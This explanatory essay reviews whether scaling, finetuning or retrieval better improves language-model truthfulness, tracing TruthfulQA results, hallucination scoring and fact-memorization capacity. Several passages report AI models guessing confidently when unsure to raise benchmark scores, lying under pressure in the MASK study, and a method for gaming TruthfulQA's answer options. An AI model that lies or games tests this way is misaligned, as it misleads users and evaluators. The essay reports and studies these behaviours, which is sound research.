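# Retrieval and finetuning as alternatives to scaling for improving the truthfulness of language models

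## What truthfulness means and the three ways to improve it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of the answers are false. Developers have three main ways to make the answers more truthful. They can scale the model up, with more parameters, training text or computing power. They can finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards chosen for the purpose. Or they can add retrieval, a search step that gives the model relevant documents as it answers.

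Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced *TruthfulQA*, a test built around popular misconceptions, and argued that scaling alone was less promising than finetuning. They thought scale would help most when combined with techniques like finetuning, and possibly retrieval. Whether they were right depends on why models produce falsehoods and what we count as a truthful answer.

### Pretraining, finetuning and retrieval

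A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters (or weights), and large models have many billions of them. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. By the end, the parameters hold grammar, style and many facts. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its parameters alone, without looking anything up.

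Nobody labels the training text as true or false. The network learns only from examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. A false sentence that many people have written is therefore as good a training example as a true one.

Finetuning starts from the pretrained network and goes on adjusting the same parameters with different material:

- In supervised finetuning, people (or a stronger model) write demonstrations of good answers, and the network learns to predict those.
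- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's own answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check, for instance against a known solution to a maths problem.

Demonstrations can show a model what a good answer looks like, including a good "I don't know". With a reward, the developer can also set how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

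Retrieval can work without changing the model's parameters. Software searches a collection of text, called the datastore, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Researchers call the language model in such a system the reader. A developer can add last week's news to the datastore without any training, but changing a fact stored in the parameters requires training the model again.

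### Why models give false answers

Sometimes the model never learned the fact. Lin and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, which multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14812 (the answer is 152,643). Multiplication at least has a pattern that a better model can pick up. Birthdays have none, and for arbitrary facts of this kind Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on errors. Leaving out some small correction terms, it is

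error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the number of things that appear only once in a sample is a good guide to how much the sample missed. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text, and pretraining tends to produce such models. A model can fall below this error rate by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

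Scale is the obvious remedy for missing facts. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that smaller models answered fewer of its short factual questions correctly than larger ones, and attributes this to their having less knowledge of the world. Retrieval is the other remedy. It looks especially attractive for long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training text, because a single mention in the datastore is enough if the search finds it.

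But a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the answer. Then they asked four ordinary questions about each fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first.

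For failures of recall, Calderon and colleagues recommend finetuning and reasoning time over further scaling. Part of the gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows comes from their definitions. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds on either of two heavily prompted tasks, but it "knows" the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. Models are also likely to have encoded facts found on Wikipedia, and might well have encoded fewer from a specialist field.

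A second cause is that the model learned something false. Lin and colleagues call an answer an imitative falsehood if it is false but likely under the training text, so that the training objective rewards it. One of their examples is GPT-3's claim that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Scaling is a doubtful remedy, because a model that predicts human text better should also predict human mistakes better. Lin and colleagues call the resulting pattern, in which performance falls as models grow, inverse scaling. Finetuning addresses the problem more directly by replacing the objective, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training after pretraining reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Retrieval helps if the datastore contains the correction, but it returns the myth if that is what the datastore contains.

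Models also guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute this to developers tuning models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

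The natural remedy is finetuning with a different reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model earned full reward for a correct answer or for openly expressing uncertainty, and nothing for an error. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test. Its accuracy on the questions it did attempt rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, and overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. (A model could earn that reward on every question by never answering at all. This one stopped well short of that.)

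A model loses fewer correct answers by abstaining when its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most progress on factual questions has come from expanding models' knowledge, and much less from improving their ability to detect the limits of that knowledge. In their simulation of a model with a 25% error rate and a typical ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, reducing errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers.

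Scale and retrieval reduce the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but neither directly removes the incentive to guess on the rest. Retrieval may even depend on the model's awareness of its own uncertainty, because a model that decides when to search needs some sign that its answer is unreliable. Yona and colleagues make this point against the idea that search makes such awareness redundant.

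### Truthfulness and honesty

Lin and colleagues define an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. "No comment" therefore counts as truthful, as does a true but irrelevant remark. Because a model could be perfectly truthful but useless by answering "No comment" to everything, they also score informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They loosely compare truthfulness and informativeness to precision and recall in a search engine, where precision is the share of results that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant documents that are returned.

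The definition follows Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who call it "narrow" truthfulness. A broadly truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements, speak clearly and be open about the limits of its knowledge. Evans and colleagues preferred the narrow version because the broad one is too vague to hold anybody to.

They also separate truthfulness from honesty. For every statement S:

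- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system is truthful if it has no false beliefs, but otherwise it will sincerely tell people wrong things. Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI because people can check a system's statements against the world without first settling what it means for a network to believe something. They also worry that if training rewards some falsehood and punishes dishonesty, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

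Honesty may nonetheless be roughly measurable. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first put models in situations with an incentive to say something false, then asked them neutral questions on the same point to establish what they "believed". A contradiction counted as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models came from several companies with different training methods, so the negative correlation does not show that scale causes lying, but it does make it hard to argue that scale prevents it. Ren and colleagues also argue that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy. This criticism is fair, because a test that asks neutral factual questions can reveal ignorance, misconceptions and guessing, but very little about lying.

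### One example, several scores

Suppose a grader sorts a model's responses into *c* correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, use three scores:

- Factual accuracy is c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions answered correctly.
- The hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a). Of the responses that were not correct, it gives the share that were wrong, as opposed to partial answers or abstentions.
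- The net score is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a). It runs from −100 to 100, and an abstention neither raises nor lowers it.

Now take two invented models and 1,000 questions, with no partly correct answers. Model A attempts nearly everything. Model B mostly abstains.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 150 |
| Incorrect | 300 | 50 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 800 |
| Factual accuracy | 60% | 15% |
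| Accuracy on attempted questions | 67% | 75% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | about 6% |
| Net score | 30 | 10 |
| Truthful (no false assertion) | 70% | 95% |

A is better on accuracy and net score, and B is better on everything else. A's hallucination rate of 75% looks very high for a model that gets two in three of its attempted questions right, because the rate excludes its 600 correct answers and divides its 300 errors by the remaining 400 responses.

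The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, but somebody looking up drug doses may want a larger penalty for errors. If each error subtracts *k* points, A's total is 600 − 300k and B's is 150 − 50k, which are equal at k = 1.8. B scores higher when *k* is larger. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a penalty openly, as a confidence threshold *t*. With a penalty of t / (1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when confidence in the answer exceeds *t*. A penalty of 1.8 corresponds to a threshold of about 64%.

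None of the scores reflects how differently the two models could be improved. Finetuning might teach A to withhold many of its 300 wrong answers, though it would lose some correct ones too. B can't get from 150 correct answers to 600 by being more cautious, because it needs more knowledge or better access to the knowledge it already has.

Real models differ in the same way. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported 24% correct, 75% wrong and 1% abstentions for its o4-mini model, and 22%, 26% and 52% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its net score is −51 against −4 for the newer one, and it avoids false assertions on only 25% of questions against 74%. In an extreme case, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed in September 2026 that a model with about one billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate on that test, 1%, while the far larger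 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Even the net score can favor abstention. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

Definitions of "hallucination" also differ. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 30% for model A instead of 75%. Yona and colleagues want to reserve the word for confident errors, so a suitably hedged wrong answer would not count.

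### What "data-efficient" can mean

People often recommend finetuning or retrieval as more data-efficient than scaling. They may mean that these methods need fewer labelled examples, which are answers that somebody wrote or judged, or less text, usually measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). They may also mean that these methods need less training compute, the number of calculations that training takes, although compute is not strictly data.

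Methods rank differently depending on whether we compare their use of text, compute or human labour. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text and compute but hardly any labels. Finetuning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, needs a moderate amount of compute and a lot of human labour, though machine-written examples are reducing the labour. The same report mentions researchers who finetuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. That figure counts only the data added during finetuning. It leaves out the finetuned model's own pretraining and the training of the state-of-the-art models whose outputs supplied the examples.

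The simplest form of retrieval needs a datastore but no new labels or further training. It adds computation to every query, because the system has to run a search and the language model has to process the retrieved passages along with the question. Jackson and colleagues describe such tools as "resource and time intensive", and consider it an advantage of models with more parametric knowledge that they need them less often. Larger models, however, generally need more computation for each word of the answer. Finetuning changes the computation per query only if it makes the answers longer or shorter. The cheapest method therefore depends on how much the model will be used. With invented prices of $10,000 for a finetuning run and a tenth of a cent for each retrieval, retrieval is cheaper for the first ten million queries and more expensive after that.

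## The 2021 argument and how its forecast fared

Lin and colleagues argued from the reasons models give false answers and used a test of 817 questions as evidence. They did not compare scaling and finetuning by labels, text or compute.

### The benchmark and its first results

Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law, conspiracies and proverbs. Most are a single short sentence. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned about the model's errors to write another 380, which they did not test on it. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so the astrological claim that Libras are friendly counts as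 false.

The models answered in full sentences, with no test examples in their prompts. Human evaluators judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions. The best model, GPT-3-175B with a "helpful" prompt that asked for careful answers, scored 58%. The answer key is debatable in places, since a second outsider disagreed with it on 7 of 100 questions when choosing between one true and one false answer. Small differences between scores above 90% would therefore mean little.

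| Model and parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, helpful prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |

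Larger models were generally less truthful. Among GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models similar in design to GPT-3, the largest was 17 percentage points less truthful than the smallest. (Lin and colleagues give the size difference between these two as 60 times, but the parameter counts in the table give 48.) Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you get seven years of bad luck.

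The mirror example also shows why the headline result is weaker than it sounds. The smallest GPT-3 gave true but uninformative answers to about 23% of the questions, and the largest to about 2%. The share of answers that were both true and informative barely changed, and was slightly higher for the largest model. Overall, scale replaced uninformative answers with informative ones, most of which were false. Informative falsehoods rose from about 58% of answers to 79%.

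Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which a model can't score by giving an empty answer. They measured how much probability each model gave to the true and false reference answers. Larger models did worse here too, so the decline was not only due to small models giving empty answers. GPT-J scored 12 points below the smallest model in its family, and no model significantly beat random guessing.

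### Were the falsehoods imitative?

A model could fail a question because of its odd wording rather than a myth in its training text, and Lin and colleagues had deliberately kept questions that GPT-3-175B failed. They offered three checks:

- They had filtered the questions only against GPT-3, yet the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models showed a similar decline. These models learned from a different but similar collection of text, so they should have picked up the same myths.
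- They changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary one. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies come from China, but rightly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. On these control questions, truthfulness rose with size in every family.
- They reworded the questions. GPT-3 gave a goldfish a memory of three seconds under both wordings, and overall scores hardly changed. (For this check they used GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that they had finetuned to predict the human verdicts.)

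The control questions are the strongest evidence, because they keep the form of the originals but remove the myth. Together, the checks make it unlikely that syntax explains the results. Lin and colleagues conceded that they could not so easily rule out "semantic" weaknesses. For example, GPT-3 answered that a monkey's paw is a talisman that grants wishes. This may be imitation, or the model may have misinterpreted a question about real monkeys, an error that a better model could learn to avoid. None of the checks compares how often the training text contains a myth with how often it contains the correction.

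The filtering probably made the largest GPT-3 look worse than it was. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.316 for the next size and 0.258 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion. The rise is small and could be noise, but it is a reason not to extend the downward trend to models larger than GPT-3.

### The argument, premise by premise

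From these results Lin and colleagues reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Larger models predict web text better.
2. Web text often repeats certain falsehoods, so a model that predicts it better will produce more of them.
3. Falsehoods of this kind make up much of what models get wrong on TruthfulQA, so making GPT-3 or GPT-J five times larger is unlikely to raise scores dramatically.
4. Prompts and finetuning can change which answers a model favors. Developers can add retrieval as well, provided that the model avoids unreliable sources.
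5. Larger models should respond more strongly to such techniques, so scaling is "most promising in conjunction with" them.

Larger models predict text better, but they may not therefore repeat more myths. The web contains both myths and corrections. A myth is more likely than a correction to follow a page of conspiracy theories, but the correction may be more likely after a page of careful answers. A better predictor should be better at telling these pages apart. GPT-3-175B could already do this to some extent. It gave true answers 58% of the time after the helpful prompt, 20% after the default one and 12.5% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

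The default prompt was a short list of trivia questions with correct answers. A good enough predictor might infer that whoever wrote those answers knew their facts, and continue in the same way. If so, inverse scaling would last only while models had learned the myths but could not yet predict when they were out of place.

Lin and colleagues' forecast about scale alone concerned a model of perhaps 900 billion parameters. They thought performance on questions with non-imitative weaknesses might improve with size, but expected this effect to be small.

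TruthfulQA offered little evidence that finetuning would improve truthfulness more than scaling. It reported no experiments on training models to be truthful, and instead cited earlier work on finetuning for other purposes. Its own evidence was the helpful prompt, which raised the share of true answers by 38 percentage points, but about 35 of those points came from answers that were true and uninformative. This is hardly surprising, since the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Similarly, the largest UnifiedQA model, which other researchers had finetuned to answer questions, gave true answers 54% of the time, but true and informative ones only 19% of the time.

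They also had not shown that larger models benefit more, because the main experiments used the helpful prompt only with the largest GPT-3. In 2022, Evans, Lin and Hilton reported that larger GPT-3 models did not give significantly more true and informative answers even with that prompt, so the expectation failed for prompting at the sizes then available.

The argument also does not address data-efficiency. Lin and colleagues reasoned from what the training objective rewards and did not count the examples, tokens or compute that any method would need. In an appendix added later, they wrote that retrieval, prompting and finetuning "appear to be more efficient" than simply increasing model size. They compared benchmark scores and parameter counts, so the comparison leaves out the cost of the human labels.

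### The first follow-up, in 2022

By February 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had newer models, which Evans and colleagues compared on the benchmark. OpenAI had used human feedback to finetune InstructGPT and WebGPT to be more truthful, and had also trained WebGPT to use a web browser. Both models improved greatly on GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher improved much less. It had 280 billion parameters and more carefully filtered training text, but had not been finetuned for truthfulness.

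Three of the new models also scored higher on the multiple-choice task as they got larger. Each trend had only three data points, and the improvement was slow. When Evans and colleagues extended InstructGPT's trend in a straight line to 10^20 parameters, more than 500 million times the size of GPT-3, the projected score was only 48%, compared with an estimated 95% for a human.

They thought this extrapolation was too pessimistic, and expected faster progress if developers increased the training and finetuning data along with the model. They were right. Just over a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of about 60% for GPT-4, and nobody has built a model with anywhere near 10^20 parameters. The extrapolation was unreliable because it extended a line through three points across nine orders of magnitude.

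Anthropic's results are a better test of the 2021 argument because they compare the same model with and without finetuning. Without it, the model got worse with size, as earlier models had. Anthropic then used a technique called context distillation, finetuning the model to behave as if a long prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless came before every question. After that, performance improved with size among the larger models. However, Gopher also improved with size, even though it had no such finetuning.

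### Base models stopped getting worse

Larger base models, which have been pretrained but not finetuned, did not keep getting less truthful, contrary to the forecast that better imitation would mean more myths.

The first signs came from other tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and eleven entries won prizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried all eleven on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. They cite TruthfulQA as an earlier example of the same U shape, though they did not run it on PaLM.

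Wei and colleagues tentatively explain the U shape by suggesting that such tasks contain a "distractor" task. Small models can do neither the distractor nor the real task, medium-sized models do the distractor instead of the real task, and large models learn to ignore the distractor. On TruthfulQA, the distractor might be completing a familiar saying. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation. On several of their U-shaped tasks, the largest model did no better than the smallest, so a U shape does not mean that a task is solved. The later prize paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), also links the U shape to distractors, as well as to misleading examples in the prompt. Neither is quite the same as imitating a common human mistake, so it remains unclear why the trend on TruthfulQA reversed.

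It did turn around, though. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives the share of true and informative answers for four families of base models:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| MPT | 29.1% (7 billion) | 35.3% (30 billion) |
| Falcon | 26.0% (7 billion) | 40.4% (40 billion) |
| Llama 1 | 27.4% (7 billion) | 48.7% (65 billion) |
| Llama 2 | 33.3% (7 billion) | 50.2% (70 billion) |

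For GPT-3 this share had stayed between 14% and 19% at every size. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first Llama models, reports that truthfulness on its own also rose, from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 47% at 13 billion.

The exact figures are less reliable than the direction. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of finetuning on open datasets, reports that the largest Llama 1 base model gave answers that were both true and informative only 31.2% of the time, 17 points below Meta's figure for the same model. The share still rose with size, from 23.6% at 7 billion parameters to 31.2% at 65 billion. The share of true answers rose faster, from 26.4% to 45.2%, while the share of informative answers fell from 96.7% to 85.8%, the reverse of the GPT-3 pattern. More than half of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from uninformative answers.

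Llama 1's largest model has about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, so parameter count can't explain its higher scores. The explanation must be its training, which used several times as much text, or differences in how people ran the test.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models from many families. They combined twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score per model, then checked how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The rank correlation was 0.70 among 27 base models and 0.81 among 26 chat models, which developers have finetuned for conversation. Among the chat models, the correlation between TruthfulQA and training compute was 0.83. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues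 concluded that, for chat models, TruthfulQA had become little more than another measure of accuracy.

This is strong evidence against continued inverse scaling, but weaker evidence that scale itself produces truthfulness. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, with better training text and more careful finetuning, and a correlation across companies can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of scale. Finetuning can't explain the result for base models, but better training text still could.

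### What finetuning added

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares a single large model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but after this training it was much better. In one example, which asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 correctly chose "yes" over the proverb. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reports that GPT-4 gave true and informative answers to 82.3% of the questions, close to the human figure of 87%. Its answers were informative 99.5% of the time, so it did not achieve this score by declining to answer.

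The same study includes Llama 1 models of several sizes, so we can check whether larger models gain more from finetuning. ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Open Assistant is a set of conversations written by volunteers. The figures show the share of answers that were true and informative.

| Llama 1 model | Finetuning data | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
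| 7 billion | Open Assistant | 23.6% | 40.9% | 17.3 points |
| 13 billion | Open Assistant | 26.2% | 48.6% | 22.4 points |
| 30 billion | ShareGPT | 28.3% | 52.5% | 24.2 points |
| 65 billion | ShareGPT | 31.2% | 63.5% | 32.3 points |

The larger model gained more from each dataset, but finetuning helped far more than size did. Going from 7 to 65 billion parameters added less than 8 points to the base model, while finetuning the smallest model on Open Assistant data added 17. Automatic grading may inflate such gains somewhat. Evans and colleagues warned in 2022 that GPT-judge overrated InstructGPT, whose long, hedged answers resembled the truthful ones in the grader's training data.

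The effect of finetuning on truthfulness depends heavily on the data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reports that finetuning the 65-billion-parameter model on a mixture of human-written datasets lowered its truthfulness slightly, from 45.2% to 42.2%, though it became more informative. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports an average fall of 25% in TruthfulQA accuracy after finetuning on human preferences, mostly from the supervised stage. If people reward answers for being agreeable, or write demonstrations without checking them, there is no particular reason to expect finetuning to remove myths.

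More recently, *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models directly for correct final answers, and added a smaller reward for sentences whose subject and object often appear together in Wikipedia. A refusal earned the same penalty as a wrong answer, so the models could not improve by abstaining. The training data did not include TruthfulQA, but scores on it rose by 5.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, 8.9 for the 8-billion version and 17.6 for the 14-billion version.

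Meta's Llama models showed the opposite pattern, gaining 10.4 points at 3 billion parameters and only 3.2 at 8 billion. Fan and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on a model's existing abilities as well as its size. Their results also show that larger models do not always score higher. Before the extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 42.7%, below the 4-billion-parameter model's 45.3%. Finetuning brought the smaller Llama model to 46.8%, about level with the larger one's 46.3% before finetuning.

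*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) replied to *Safetywashing* by dividing performance on the test into background knowledge and "truthful orientation", roughly a tendency to give the true answer rather than the popular one. If every company's finetuning instilled truthful orientation equally well, the remaining differences between chat models would mostly reflect knowledge, and scores would track general capability, as Ren and colleagues found. Evans and colleagues accept that inverse scaling has ended even for base models, but they point out that base models score substantially below chat models of equal general capability, which is hard to explain unless finetuning itself raises scores.

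The slopes in *Safetywashing* fit this account. As capability rises, TruthfulQA scores climb about a quarter faster among chat models than among base models.

### Flaws in the test

Much of this later evidence comes from the multiple-choice version, which turned out to have a serious weakness. Many of its wrong options are paraphrases of one another. Since only one option can be right, a test-taker can discard the paraphrases and pick the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% in this way without seeing the question. (A working version got about two thirds right.)

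A model can use this trick only if it sees the options together. Lin and colleagues had scored each answer separately, but many later testers put all the options in the prompt. Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a version that has one right and one wrong answer per question, and found that models' scores on the old and new versions correlated very closely. They also argued that models relying on the trick should have scored lower on the new version, whereas nearly all scored higher. This argument is weak because random guessing gets 50% with two options and only about 20% with five or six. The close correlation is better evidence that the old rankings were sound.

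Even the two-option version contains clues in the surface form of the answers. *Judging by the Cover* describes a cleaned subset of 476 pairs, on which a classifier that uses only surface features does barely better than chance. Across 14 open-weight models, the ranking on this subset had a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking on the full set. The clues therefore seem to distort the models' scores more than their ranking.

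Leakage is harder to assess. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them. OpenAI checked GPT-4's pretraining text for several benchmarks, but according to a footnote in its technical report, it did not check the finetuning data for TruthfulQA, and GPT-4's large gain came from finetuning. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) marks some of its own trained variants because their training data overlapped with the test questions. Leakage could also help explain why base models improved, since larger models memorize more of their training text.

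Scores from different papers are now hardly comparable. *A Controlled Study* lists 76.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Fan and colleagues give the newer and slightly larger Qwen3-8B only 42.7%. Changing the format or grader can evidently move a score more than several years of progress does. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists scores from 51.1% to 67.0% for large finetuned open-weight models, but their order probably means little. Comparisons within a single paper, with the same questions and grader, are much more reliable.

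### Which part of the forecast held

Lin and colleagues were right that a somewhat larger GPT-3 would not have solved the problem. Gopher was larger but only a little better, and the GPT-4 base model improved only modestly on GPT-3.5. But they were wrong about the underlying trend, at least as a general rule. Their theory implied that imitative falsehoods would become more common as models got better at predicting text, yet across several families of base models they have become less common. Leakage may explain some of this, but Lin and colleagues also underestimated how much a better predictor can learn about when a myth is out of place.

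The 2021 argument for finetuning held up, but only for finetuning that rewards true answers. Finetuning a model on what people like or write can leave it no more truthful, or make it less so.

The best-supported claim is that scale works best together with finetuning. Anthropic's models got better with size only after finetuning, and the larger Llama 1 models gained more than the smaller ones from the same data. The newer Llama models in Fan and colleagues' experiment are the main exception. The claim also explains why scale came to look so much better than it did in 2021. By the time most people used large models, developers had already finetuned them.

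## The case for larger models

The case for scale is that a model needs more parameters to store more facts, and that a model that stores more facts has fewer occasions to generate a false answer. Lin and colleagues doubted that a larger model would stop repeating myths, but most factual questions, such as what year a particular bridge opened, have no popular wrong answer. Without retrieval, a model has to store the answers to these questions in its parameters.

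### How many facts fit in a parameter

To measure how many facts a model can store, researchers must know exactly how much information its training text contains, and nobody knows that for the web. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore generated short English biographies of millions of imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They drew almost all these details at random, so a model could not infer one from another.

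The information in a random fact, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it could have had. The birth dates had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so each one holds log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. A whole biography holds 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters and calculated from their predictions how many bits each had learned. When the training text repeated each fact 1,000 times, the models reached about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width. None exceeded 2.3. After finetuning on questions about half of the people described in the text, the models could also answer questions about the other half, so they had learned more than strings of words.

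At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for about 290 million of the biographies or 870 million birth dates, again without the names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, although that is a rough guess from the number of words.

Although 7 billion parameters are enough for Wikipedia, real models of that size do not know everything in it, so there is still a reason to want a trillion. The same experiments suggest that the training data is responsible. When each fact was repeated 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was also "junk", in this case biographies of people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them, the capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20.

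Much of the web is probably junk in this sense, so real models may use only a small part of their capacity. This makes better data a serious alternative to more parameters. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every useful biography, as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, the loss of capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a similar capacity by a different method in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, their models memorized details until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead. They mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store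 about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Such a model has to discard nearly all the detail in its training text, and a larger one can keep more of it.

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used real facts from a table of companies and from Wikidata, a public database, and found that the number of facts a model could memorize rose linearly with its size. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) had already reported a roughly linear relationship, with a 160-million-parameter model storing seven million facts. Lu and colleagues extrapolated from their results to estimate that memorizing all 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

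That is about 67 parameters per fact, compared with 8 for one of Allen-Zhu and Li's birth dates. The difference probably comes partly from the shorter training and partly from the facts themselves, since a Wikidata answer can be any of a huge number of people, places and things. Models also store some facts inefficiently. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts.

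In 2024 Lu and colleagues called memorizing all public facts "almost implausible" in ordinary pretraining, because it would take a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the facts. A trillion parameters is no longer unusual, and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. The hundred passes are still a problem, because pretraining usually goes through most of its text only about once. That one pass may contain a famous fact thousands of times but an obscure fact only once or twice. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models could hardly memorize facts accurately with fewer than 35 passes.

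A newer study, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), seems at first to overturn these estimates. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues searched for the smallest model that could perfectly memorize a given set of random facts, and tuned the training far more carefully than earlier researchers had. They found that capacity grew exponentially with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. They suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more information than people had thought.

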